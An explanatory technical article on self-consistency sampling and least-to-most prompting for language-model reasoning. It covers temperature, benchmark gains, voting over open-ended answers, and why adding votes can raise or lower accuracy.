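# Self-consistency sampling and least-to-most prompting: accuracy, reliability and computing cost

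## What do the two methods do?

Self-consistency and least-to-most prompting are ways to get better answers from a large language model on problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems. Neither changes the model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed running a model many times on the same problem and returning the most common answer. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) proposed having the model split a problem into simpler sub-questions and answer them in order, with the earlier answers kept in the prompt.

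### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as a model's smallest units: words, parts of words, single characters or even bytes. The model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token, so each choice becomes part of the input for every later one.

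Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. The alternative is to draw the token at random according to the probabilities. One complete output drawn this way is a sample, and two samples for the same prompt can differ from the first word on. Temperature controls how much randomness enters each draw. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

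*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Dividing by a small *T* widens the gaps between the scores, and dividing by a large one narrows them. Teaching material from the database company Neo4j gives an example with three candidate words. At a temperature of 1, "spaceman" has a probability of 66.5%, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. The probability of "spaceman" rises to 86.7% at 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at 2, but the ranking of the words stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the top token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. In practice, even a setting of 0 does not make results fully repeatable, according to Real Python, a site for programmers.

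The other ingredient is a few-shot prompt, which gives the model a few solved examples followed by the new problem. The model continues the pattern without further training. Each example usually paired a question with only its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added worked reasoning between the question and the answer, and large models then wrote out their own reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In the paper's opening illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples with only answers, but after examples with reasoning it worked through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

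Writing the steps down seems to help because of their content, which has to come before the answer so that the model can use it when generating later tokens. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation from extra tokens could explain the benefit by having the model print a row of dots in place of the steps. It did about as well as it did with no steps. Putting the steps after the answer did not help either.

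### One problem, four treatments

A bicycle trip problem used by Wang and colleagues shows the differences well. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The correct answer is 25 miles. The single greedy chain and the first two sampled chains below are based on outputs in the paper from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The other outputs are made up to complete the illustration.

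For a **direct answer**, the examples in the prompt contain only questions and answers, so the model has to produce the number straight away. If it outputs 45, which is the distance from the start to the second stop, a reader can't tell whether the model got halfway through the problem or guessed.

With greedy decoding, PaLM produced one chain of thought, which subtracted the 20 miles Henry travelled before stopping from the 60 he travelled in total and gave 40. The chain leaves out the last 15 miles. A reader can find that mistake in the chain but couldn't have found it from the number alone. Running greedy decoding again would only reproduce it.

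**Five sampled chains and a vote.** The prompt stays the same, and the software draws five samples at a temperature above zero.

| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | The second stop is at 60 − 15 = 45; 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 + 15 | 35 |
| 5 | The two outer stretches make 35; 60 − 35 | 25 |

A short program extracts the five final answers, counts them and returns 25. Agreement, the share of samples that give the winning answer, is three out of five, or 60%. Researchers call this procedure a majority vote even when the winner has less than half the votes. If sample 5 had ended in 30, for example, 25 would still have won with two votes.

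The program counts only the final answers. Samples 1 and 2 reach 25 by different routes, but they count as much as two identical chains would. The program also can't check whether an answer is correct. If three of the five samples had left out the last 15 miles, the vote would have returned 40, with the same 60% agreement.

Least-to-most prompting starts with decomposition, which means asking the model what it needs to work out first. In this example, the model writes one intermediate question, "How far into the trip was the second stop?" The original question becomes the second sub-question. The software sends the intermediate question to the model, which answers 60 − 15 = 45 miles. The software then adds that answer to the prompt and sends the original question, which now takes only one subtraction, 45 − 20 = 25.

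Least-to-most prompting has no vote, and each call depends on the ones before it. The five self-consistency samples can run at the same time, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In least-to-most prompting, the second sub-question has to wait for the answer to the first, and any mistake in that answer carries over. If the model had placed the second stop at mile 15, the final subtraction would have used 15. But the user gets a short list of intermediate claims to check, each simpler than the original problem.

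### Two papers from one group

Both methods came out of the Brain Team at Google Research. Six people, including Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou, co-wrote both papers and the chain-of-thought paper. The experiments used PaLM, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and other models of that generation. Their developers had not trained them to reason at length, so the prompt had to elicit any reasoning in the output.

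Self-consistency was designed to reduce the risk of relying on a single chain of reasoning. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and one poor choice early on can spoil the rest of the chain. Random sampling isn't bound to the most likely token, but a single sample may happen to be a poor one. Wang and colleagues observed that a hard problem often has several routes to its one right answer, and hypothesised that correct chains, however different, would agree on the final answer more often than incorrect chains would. Earlier work had trained a second model, called a verifier, to score solutions and pick out good ones. Self-consistency instead takes a vote among the sampled answers, which requires no second model or additional training data. A program must be able to match the answers against each other, so the method suits numbers or multiple-choice letters much better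 than essays.

Least-to-most prompting addresses a different weakness of chain-of-thought prompting, which often fails when the new problem is harder than the examples in the prompt, for instance when the examples take two steps and the problem takes eight. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the name from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts. One set of few-shot examples shows the model how to split a problem into sub-questions, and another shows it how to answer a sub-question using earlier answers. For some tasks, a single prompt can cover both stages.

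Self-consistency has the model attempt the same problem several times, without making any attempt easier. Least-to-most prompting breaks the problem into simpler sub-questions, which the model answers in order within a single attempt. Zhou and colleagues note that the two methods can be combined, for example by sampling several answers to a sub-question and voting on them.

### Models trained to reason

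OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced it as a model trained to produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds. Models of this kind, called reasoning models, write the chain because of their training, without needing examples or instructions that ask for one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model under training writes 16 solutions. A rule compares each final answer with the known correct one, or a compiler runs the code against test cases, and every solution receives a reward *r_i*. Part of that reward, with the same weight as correctness, is for marking off the reasoning with the required tags, but nothing in it depends on how the reasoning goes. The algorithm then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

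*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and, leaving the format part aside, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes the token choices in the correct solutions more probable and those in the incorrect ones less probable. Over thousands of such steps, the responses grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier work and alternative approaches. OpenAI similarly reports that o1 learned to break tricky steps into simpler ones and to switch approach when the current one was not working.

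Reasoning models can try several approaches to a problem and break it into parts. These operations are close to the ones that the 2022 methods imposed from outside, which is why reasoning models reopened the question of what either method adds. But when a reasoning model tries a second approach, the first is already in its input and can influence it, whereas self-consistency draws its samples separately. Least-to-most prompting also produces a list of sub-answers that a user can read, which is different from a decomposition somewhere inside a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's current developer guide describes its models as breaking down the prompt and considering several approaches, but the company does not return the text of that reasoning.

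Parts of the original set-up also cannot be run on the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that thinking is always on in those models and that developers should leave temperature out of their requests. On such models nobody can run the direct answer from the bicycle example, or compare a vote with a greedy chain as Wang and colleagues did. Sending the same question five times and counting the answers still works. Least-to-most prompting originally used few-shot examples to teach decomposition, but DeepSeek found that such examples consistently made R1 worse, and *DeepSeek-R1* advises users simply to describe the problem.

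Despite this, voting is still used in practice. OpenAI and DeepSeek both published voted scores for their reasoning models alongside single-answer scores. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, still counts voting among the most widely used techniques of its kind. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (November 2026) examines when further reasoning or checking should replace the voted answer.

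Althoubi uses Qwen3, an openly available model family in which reasoning can be switched on or off while the model stays the same. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing an old model with a new one, because those usually also differ in size and training data.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on both methods comes from a small number of standard test sets.

| Benchmark | Task | Form of the answer |
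|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps | A number |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems in mathematics | A number or expression |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 15 problems for the strongest US high-school students | A whole number |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options |
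| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions from many academic and professional subjects | One of up to ten options |
| SCAN | Simple English commands to translate into actions: "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK | A sequence of actions |
| DROP | Questions about a passage of text that call for counting, comparison or arithmetic | Usually a number or short phrase |

The form of the answer affects how often wrong samples agree in a vote. Wrong answers to an AIME problem can scatter over hundreds of values, but GPQA Diamond offers only three wrong options, so mistaken samples will often coincide by chance. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and by September 2024 OpenAI considered GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, too easy to tell the best models apart. SCAN's commands are trivial for a person, but researchers use them to test whether a system can handle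 longer combinations of familiar parts. In its "length split", the test commands require longer action sequences than any in the training set.

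## How does voting over sampled answers work, and how much did it raise accuracy?

### From the prompt to the count

Wang and colleagues reused Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts. For most of the arithmetic benchmarks, the prompt contained the same eight solved examples, each ending with "The answer is" and the result. For the commonsense benchmarks, it contained four to seven examples with handwritten reasoning. Models tend to copy the format of the examples, so most outputs end the same way, which makes the final answers easier to find and count.

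Next, the software draws *m* samples for the same prompt and question. For Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model, Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 and limited the choice for each token to the 40 most probable options. This limit, called top-k sampling, excludes very unlikely tokens that could cause errors in the reasoning. For GPT-3, they used a temperature of 0.7 and no top-k limit. Voting kept its advantage when they varied these settings on LaMDA and PaLM.

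Each sample *i* now consists of some reasoning *r_i* and a final answer *a_i*. A small program finds the phrase "The answer is" and takes the first number after it, or the whole answer text for a commonsense question. It then returns

*a_best* = argmax_a Σ_i 1(*a_i* = *a*)

The term 1(*a_i* = *a*) equals 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*. The argmax is the answer with the most votes. If two answers tie, the program returns the one that appeared first.

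### Adding up the routes to an answer

Although the program ignores the reasoning, the vote still takes account of how many routes lead to an answer. If *x* is the prompt with its question, the probability that a sample ends in *a* is the sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead there:

*p*(*a* | *x*) = Σ_r *p*(*r*, *a* | *x*)

Suppose the most probable chain for Henry's bicycle trip has a probability of 20% and ends in 40, and five other chains have a probability of 12% each and all end in 25. A search for the most probable chain returns 40. But 25 has a total probability of 60%, so a vote over enough samples will almost always return 25.

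Nobody can list all the chains a real model might produce, but they can be sampled. Each chain turns up about as often as its probability implies, so the share of votes for an answer estimates *p*(*a* | *x*), the summed probability of the chains that lead to it. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, give the variance of this estimate as *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of samples. For an answer with a true probability of 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with 5 samples and 8 points with 40. Extra samples reduce only this sampling error, so they don't help when the model favours a wrong answer.

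A recent experiment supports the idea that the total is what matters. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) compared voting with power sampling, which favours complete outputs (reasoning and answer together) to which the model gives a high probability. On MATH-500, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 80.6% of the time with single samples, 76.2% with power sampling and 92.0% with a vote over 32 samples. Part of the vote's lead may come from the cap of 8,192 tokens per output, because a vote can still succeed when some samples hit the cap before reaching an answer.

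If the probabilities of chains matter, then giving every sample exactly one vote looks wasteful. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability of the text behind it. The raw probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so it punishes length: at an average of 0.9 per token, 20 extra tokens cut a chain's weight to about an eighth. They found that raw weights did significantly worse than a plain count. A fairer weight for a text of *K* tokens *t_1* … *t_K* takes the average per token:

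*w_i* = exp( (1/*K*) Σ_k log *p*(*t_k* | *x*, *t_1* … *t_(k−1)*) )

With these length-normalised weights, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The weights made almost no difference because PaLM assigned about the same probability to right and wrong outputs. Weighting also counts probability twice, because probable chains already appear more often among the samples. Zhou, Tan and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of distinct chains only.

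### The gains in 2022

The main experiments used UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B from Google and GPT-3 from OpenAI. For each question, Wang and colleagues took a vote over 40 sampled answers. They repeated the procedure 10 times, averaged the results and compared the average with the result of a single greedy chain from the same prompt. AQuA contains algebra questions with five options, MultiArith contains simple arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

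| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | MultiArith | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 10.7 → 15.0 | 51.4 → 55.7 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 79.0 → 80.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 96.2 → 100.0 | 79.0 → 81.5 |

*Accuracy in percent: one greedy chain → vote over 40 samples.*

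For PaLM, voting removed 41% of the errors on GSM8K but only 8% of those on CommonsenseQA. PaLM still got a fifth of the commonsense questions wrong, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues expected voting to help most on problems that take deliberate, multi-step reasoning, because these can be solved in many ways. Many commonsense questions depend on a single judgement, which leaves few ways for the sampled reasoning to differ. PaLM's 6.3-point gain on StrategyQA fits this explanation, since the yes-or-no questions in that benchmark require several facts.

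Voting can only pick an answer that is among the samples. It raised UL2-20B's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.2 points, but the model still got more than 90% of the problems wrong. On a task that involved joining letters from four words, the model scored 0% with or without voting.

The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 given extra training on 7,500 examples and paired with a verifier. PaLM slightly exceeded that with one greedy chain, so it reached that level because of its size and the chain-of-thought prompt. Voting alone added another 17.9 points.

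These numbers are now out of date. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) took votes over ten sampled answers from each of two Meta Llama models. Voting raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.2% to 92.2%, but the 70-billion-parameter model, which started at 95.9%, gained only one percentage point.

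Voting also made chain-of-thought prompting helpful on some tasks where it had lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues found that PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% when it reasoned first, and 88.4% when it reasoned first and the answers were put to a vote. The comparison with direct answering is somewhat uneven, because the vote drew on 40 attempts at each question instead of one.

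Voting raised accuracy with several different prompts, including a faulty one. With three different handwritten sets of examples, it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 16.4 to 17.9 points. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones, LaMDA's accuracy with greedy decoding fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting with the same faulty prompt reached 23.4%. The largest gain came from a prompt that told PaLM to reason step by step but gave no examples. PaLM scored 43.0% with one chain of reasoning and 69.2% with a vote over 40.

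### Where the variety has to come from

A single sampled reasoning chain tends to be less accurate than the greedy one. On AQuA, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and averaged 19.7% with a single sample. Voting over five samples raised accuracy to 24.9%, slightly above greedy decoding.

Beam search uses extra computation to find one probable text rather than a varied set. At each step it extends several partial texts, called beams, and keeps the most probable ones, then returns the best complete text. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of beams from one to 40, accuracy on AQuA fell from 23.6% to 10.2%. A vote over the 40 finished beams reached 24.2%, compared with 26.9% for a vote over 40 samples. They attribute the gap to the beams being too similar, which is plausible, but they tested only UL2-20B, their weakest model. Random guessing would score 20% on AQuA, so wide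 beams must also have damaged the outputs in some other way for beam search to score only 10.2%.

Another alternative draws the same number of samples and returns the answer from the most probable one. It improved GPT-3's accuracy, but by much less than voting did. Both methods start from equally varied samples, so the comparison shows the effect of counting how many samples reached each answer, which only voting does.

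The best test of variety keeps the number of votes at 40 and changes only where the answers come from. Wang and colleagues ran it with PaLM on GSM8K:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One greedy chain, no vote | 56.5% |
| Greedy chains from 40 sets of examples | 58.9% |
| Greedy chains from 40 orderings of the examples | 59.6% |
| 40 samples from one prompt | 74.4% |
| 40 samples, with different sets of examples | 75.4% |
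| 40 samples, with different orderings | 73.8% |

Changing the prompt while keeping greedy decoding raised accuracy by about 3 points, while random sampling from one unchanged prompt raised it by almost 18. Changing the prompt as well as sampling made little further difference. For this model and benchmark, the useful variety came from random choices within the reasoning.

The self-consistency experiments also included a vote between different models. Combining one greedy chain each from LaMDA and PaLM gave 36.9% accuracy, far below PaLM on its own. With two voters, every disagreement is a tie, and 36.9% is almost exactly the average of the two models' separate scores, so the result shows little about whether variety between equally strong models would help.

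Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10 samples, which they say captures most of the gain. In their results for UL2-20B, 10 samples brought 78% of the improvement that 40 brought over a single sample on AQuA, but only 54% on MultiArith. Both percentages are rough because the scores vary between runs. Harder problems can need more samples. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, drew up to 256 samples per problem from the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 52.8% with one sample to 58.2% with 4, 67.3% with 16 and 71.9% with 256.

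### Answers that a program cannot match

Vote counting works only if the program counts equivalent answers as the same answer. If five samples end in 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 2 and 2, exact matching returns 2, with two votes, even though three samples gave one half. In mathematics, software that tests whether two expressions are equivalent can fix this, and Arzhantsev and colleagues used such a tool to grade MATH-500.

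Voting is harder to apply to code and prose. Two programs can do the same job with different variable names and a different structure, and two good summaries may not share a sentence. *ModeX* (2026) states that a majority can't be counted directly when the number of possible outputs is infinite. If no two samples match, each has one vote and the voting program returns the first, which is the same as not voting. Arzhantsev and colleagues found almost no benefit from voting on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 22.7% to 22.9%. The same method had added 11 points to the model's score in mathematics.

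For code, one way round the problem is to run the programs and count those that produce the same output as agreeing. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, tested a method that doesn't require running anything. They put all the sampled responses into a new prompt and asked the model to choose the most consistent one. With eight samples, this nearly matched the ordinary vote on GSM8K, at 90.2% against 90.4% for Google's PaLM 2-L. On BIRD-SQL, where the model writes database queries, it reached 45.5%, compared with 45.6% for running the queries and 42.4% for greedy decoding. It also improved free-text answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the share of PaLM 2-L's answers rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7%.

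The evidence from summaries is weaker. Chen and colleagues scored summaries of government reports by their overlap with an expert's summary. Choosing the most consistent of the sampled summaries raised the score from 38.8 to 40.2, but choosing the most detailed one raised it to 42.4. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily have much to do with agreement among the samples.

Universal self-consistency also depends on the model's ability to read and compare many long texts at once. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when they increased the number of responses from 8 to 16, and attributed this to long prompts and the model's imperfect counting. Ontalvilla and colleagues found similar problems with newer models. The method's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell by about two points as the number of candidates grew, and Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH-500 were so long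 that at most eight fit in the prompt.

Oh and Lee measured how often the response a model chose contained the most common answer. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama chose such a response 72.2% of the time, compared with the 64.2% expected from picking one of the ten responses at random. The 70-billion-parameter model did so 91.1% of the time. A small model asked to find the consensus is therefore doing something rather different from voting, and some of its successes come from choosing a correct answer when the most common answer was wrong.

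Other methods measure how similar the responses are instead of asking the model to judge them. Ontalvilla and colleagues use a separate model to convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program groups the embeddings into clusters and returns the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster. With 256 samples, this raised Qwen3-8B's score on HumanEval from 83.5% to 88.1% without running any of the code. On news summaries, the gain was under one point for both 8-billion-parameter models.

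Where identical answers can be counted exactly, voting is still more accurate than clustering. On MATH-500, with 256 samples from the smaller Llama, accuracy was 63.9% when clustering whole responses, 69.2% when clustering only the final answers and 71.9% with the ordinary vote. Embeddings of whole responses also reflect wording and the order of the argument, so two responses with the same answer can end up far apart. It is unclear whether clustering works the way voting does, because taking the response nearest the centre of all the samples was just as accurate for this Llama model, although it was 4.5 points worse for Qwen3-8B.

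Oh and Lee train a similarity measure to select the response. They add six special tokens after each response and adjust only those tokens' embeddings, so that responses with the same answer get similar representations and those with different answers get dissimilar ones. On MATH, the selected response contained the most common answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% when the same model judged the responses itself. On tasks with long answers, average accuracy was less than a point above universal self-consistency for all three models tested. The clearer benefit was speed, although the method requires a training step first. Selection added at most 0.9% to the running time, while having the model read all the candidates added between 7% and 18%.

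Arzhantsev and colleagues combine chains of thought before the model writes any final answer. The model first writes 32 separate chains, then composes one answer. At each position in that answer, the software favours tokens that are probable after many of the chains. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench from 29.6% to about 34% or 35%, compared with 30.9% for voting. On MATH-500, the method scored slightly lower than voting. It requires access to the model's token probabilities.

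Researchers still use both exact counts and a model's judgement to find the most common answer. *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on combining different styles of reasoning, uses votes over 8 and 16 samples as baselines. For exam questions and abstract puzzles, a program counts identical answers. For open-ended questions about finance, a model reads the candidates and names the most common answer, as in universal self-consistency. Chen and colleagues saw universal self-consistency begin to do worse on GSM8K at 16 samples, though with a model from 2023.

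## When does the vote settle on the right answer, and when on a wrong one?

### What the vote converges to

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces that answer. If one answer is more probable than every other (the modal answer), the vote eventually settles on it, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the modal answer is correct.

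Whether the vote settles on the right answer depends on how the model's errors are distributed as well as how often the model is right. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time on each of two problems. On the first, the errors are spread over six wrong answers with a probability of 10% each, so with enough samples the vote settles on the correct answer. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 45% and three others have 5% each, so the vote settles on the 45% answer.

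| Samples | Six errors at 10% | One error at 45%, three at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 43% |
| 40 | about 99% | about 37% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | about 29% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | about 4% |

*Probability that the vote returns the correct answer.*

On the second problem, the correct answer becomes slightly more likely to win at first, because a few votes are enough to rule out the three rare errors. After that, only the two most common answers matter, and the wrong one comes up more often.

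Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give a similar example in *Which Answers Agree?*, using a fixed pool of 20 responses, 8 of which give the correct answer. A vote over nine responses from the pool is right 20.5% of the time if the pool's 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% if they all differ. The two cases look the same in a log that records only which responses were correct.

The speed of convergence depends on the margin, which is the modal answer's probability minus that of the runner-up. For *n* samples, *A* possible answers and a margin of γ, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that

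P(the vote returns the modal answer) ≥ 1 − (*A* − 1) exp(−*n*γ²/2)

The bound depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many samples for the same guarantee. The vote settles faster on the first problem above because its margin is 30 points, compared with 5 points on the second. The bound is very conservative. For the first problem with 40 samples, it guarantees a probability of less than 1%, while the actual probability is about 99%.

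### Does the model have to be right more than half the time?

People often explain voting with the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. Each member votes independently and has the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing correctly. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1.

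*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models and states that the vote approaches 100% accuracy if *p* is above 0.5. It correctly adds that a model with *p* = 0.3 can still succeed if its errors are diverse. But it also states that the accuracy of self-consistency "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, and the problem with a 45% error is a counterexample.

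Being right more than half the time is enough on any single problem, since no other answer can then be more probable. It is only necessary when there are two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the jury theorem to any number of options. They proved that if the voters are independent and each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option's chance of winning the most votes approaches 1. Their calculations also show how long this can take:

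| Probability of each option (correct one first) | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes | 301 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 66.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% | nearly 100% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% | nearly 100% |
| 30%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 36.0% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 98.0% |

*Probability that the correct option wins outright.*

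A group of voters who are each right 35% of the time can be more reliable than a group who are each right 40% of the time, if the first group's errors are more scattered.

Language models often reach the right answer by vote even when fewer than half of their samples are correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with one billion parameters, on MATH-500. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came on problems that the model got wrong at least half the time. Gui and colleagues found a smaller effect in newer reasoning models. Across 104 combinations of model and task, accuracy with nine votes was a median of 5.78 percentage points higher than the share of cases in which more than half the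 samples were correct.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that votes are independent. No sample influences another, but they all answer the same problem, and if it contains a trap, they are all more likely to get it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. For any particular problem, the votes are plausibly independent, but the chance that each is correct can't be assumed to exceed one half, because some problems are misleading. Averaged over all problems, that chance may well exceed one half, but the votes are no longer independent, because one error makes others on the same problem more likely. So a benchmark score of 67% does not mean that the model has a 67% chance of success on each problem, and Condorcet's formula doesn't apply to the score.

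### What two more votes change

When there are only two possible answers, an exact formula gives the effect of extra votes. Suppose 2*m* − 1 votes have been counted, an odd number so that there can be no tie, and two more are added. They can change the winner only if it leads by a single vote, *m* to *m* − 1.

If the correct answer is one vote behind, two correct votes rescue it. The probability of that whole sequence is

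C(2*m* − 1, *m*) *p*^(*m*+1) (1 − *p*)^*m*

Here C(2*m* − 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* of the 2*m* − 1 votes go to the leading answer. If the correct answer is one vote ahead, two wrong votes overturn it, with probability

C(2*m* − 1, *m*) *p*^*m* (1 − *p*)^(*m*+1)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy from 2*m* − 1 to 2*m* + 1 votes:

**gain = C(2*m* − 1, *m*) *p*^*m* (1 − *p*)^*m* (2*p* − 1)**

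Every factor except the last is positive when *p* lies between 0 and 1. Each extra pair of votes makes the vote more accurate on problems where *p* is above one half, makes it less accurate where *p* is below one half, and has no effect where *p* is exactly one half.

A benchmark contains both kinds of problem. Suppose that 60% of the problems are easy, with *p* = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with *p* = 0.4:

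| Samples | Easy problems | Hard problems | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| 51 | nearly 100% | 7.4% | 63.0% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2.1% | 60.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five samples and ends 7 points below where it started. The first few votes correct most of the occasional errors on easy problems. By seven samples, few of those errors remain, but accuracy on hard problems, where the vote is closer, can still fall a lot.

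The formula also gives the general conditions. Let α be the share of easy problems, *p_1* the success rate on them and *p_2* the rate on hard ones. An extra pair of votes raises overall accuracy when

α(2*p_1* − 1) / [(1 − α)(1 − 2*p_2*)] > [*p_2*(1 − *p_2*) / (*p_1*(1 − *p_1*))]^*m*

The left side of the inequality stays fixed while the right side changes with *m*. If *p_1* + *p_2* is greater than 1, the easy problems are further from one half than the hard ones. The fraction in the square brackets on the right is then above 1 and its power grows without limit, so extra votes must eventually lower accuracy. Accuracy rises first if the inequality holds at *m* = 1, and falls from the start if it doesn't. If *p_1* + *p_2* is less than 1, the right side shrinks towards zero and extra votes raise accuracy, either from the start or after an initial fall.

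In the example, the left side is 5.25 and the right side is about 1.88^*m*, which gives 1.88, 3.54 and 6.67 for the first three values of *m*. The third pair of extra votes, from five to seven, is therefore the first that lowers accuracy. With these success rates, the first pair raises accuracy whenever easy problems make up more than about 35% of the benchmark.

### The rise and fall in real data

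Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this pattern with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. They collected 400 answers to each question, sampled from them to hold votes of different sizes, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of answers per vote increased, both on high-school physics questions and on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to check against evidence.

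On one of the AVeriTeC claims, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so with enough votes the most common verdict is almost certain to be correct. On another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding votes makes the wrong verdict almost certain to win.

When the researchers separated easy questions from hard ones, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. This is nearly true by definition, because they call a question easy if an unlimited vote would get it right. The shape of the overall curve is better evidence, and they could also predict it well after fitting a model of each question's difficulty to a few vote sizes. In simulations with two possible answers, their formula for the best number of samples matched the observed optimum in all 15 mixtures they tried. The optimum ranged from 1 to 30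 samples and was five for the 60/40 mixture above.

The experiment used a temperature of only 0.1, compared with the 0.5 and 0.7 that Wang and colleagues used for LaMDA and GPT-3. With so little randomness, a vote has fewer occasional errors to correct. A different temperature can also change which answer is most common, so a question that is hard at one setting may be easy at another.

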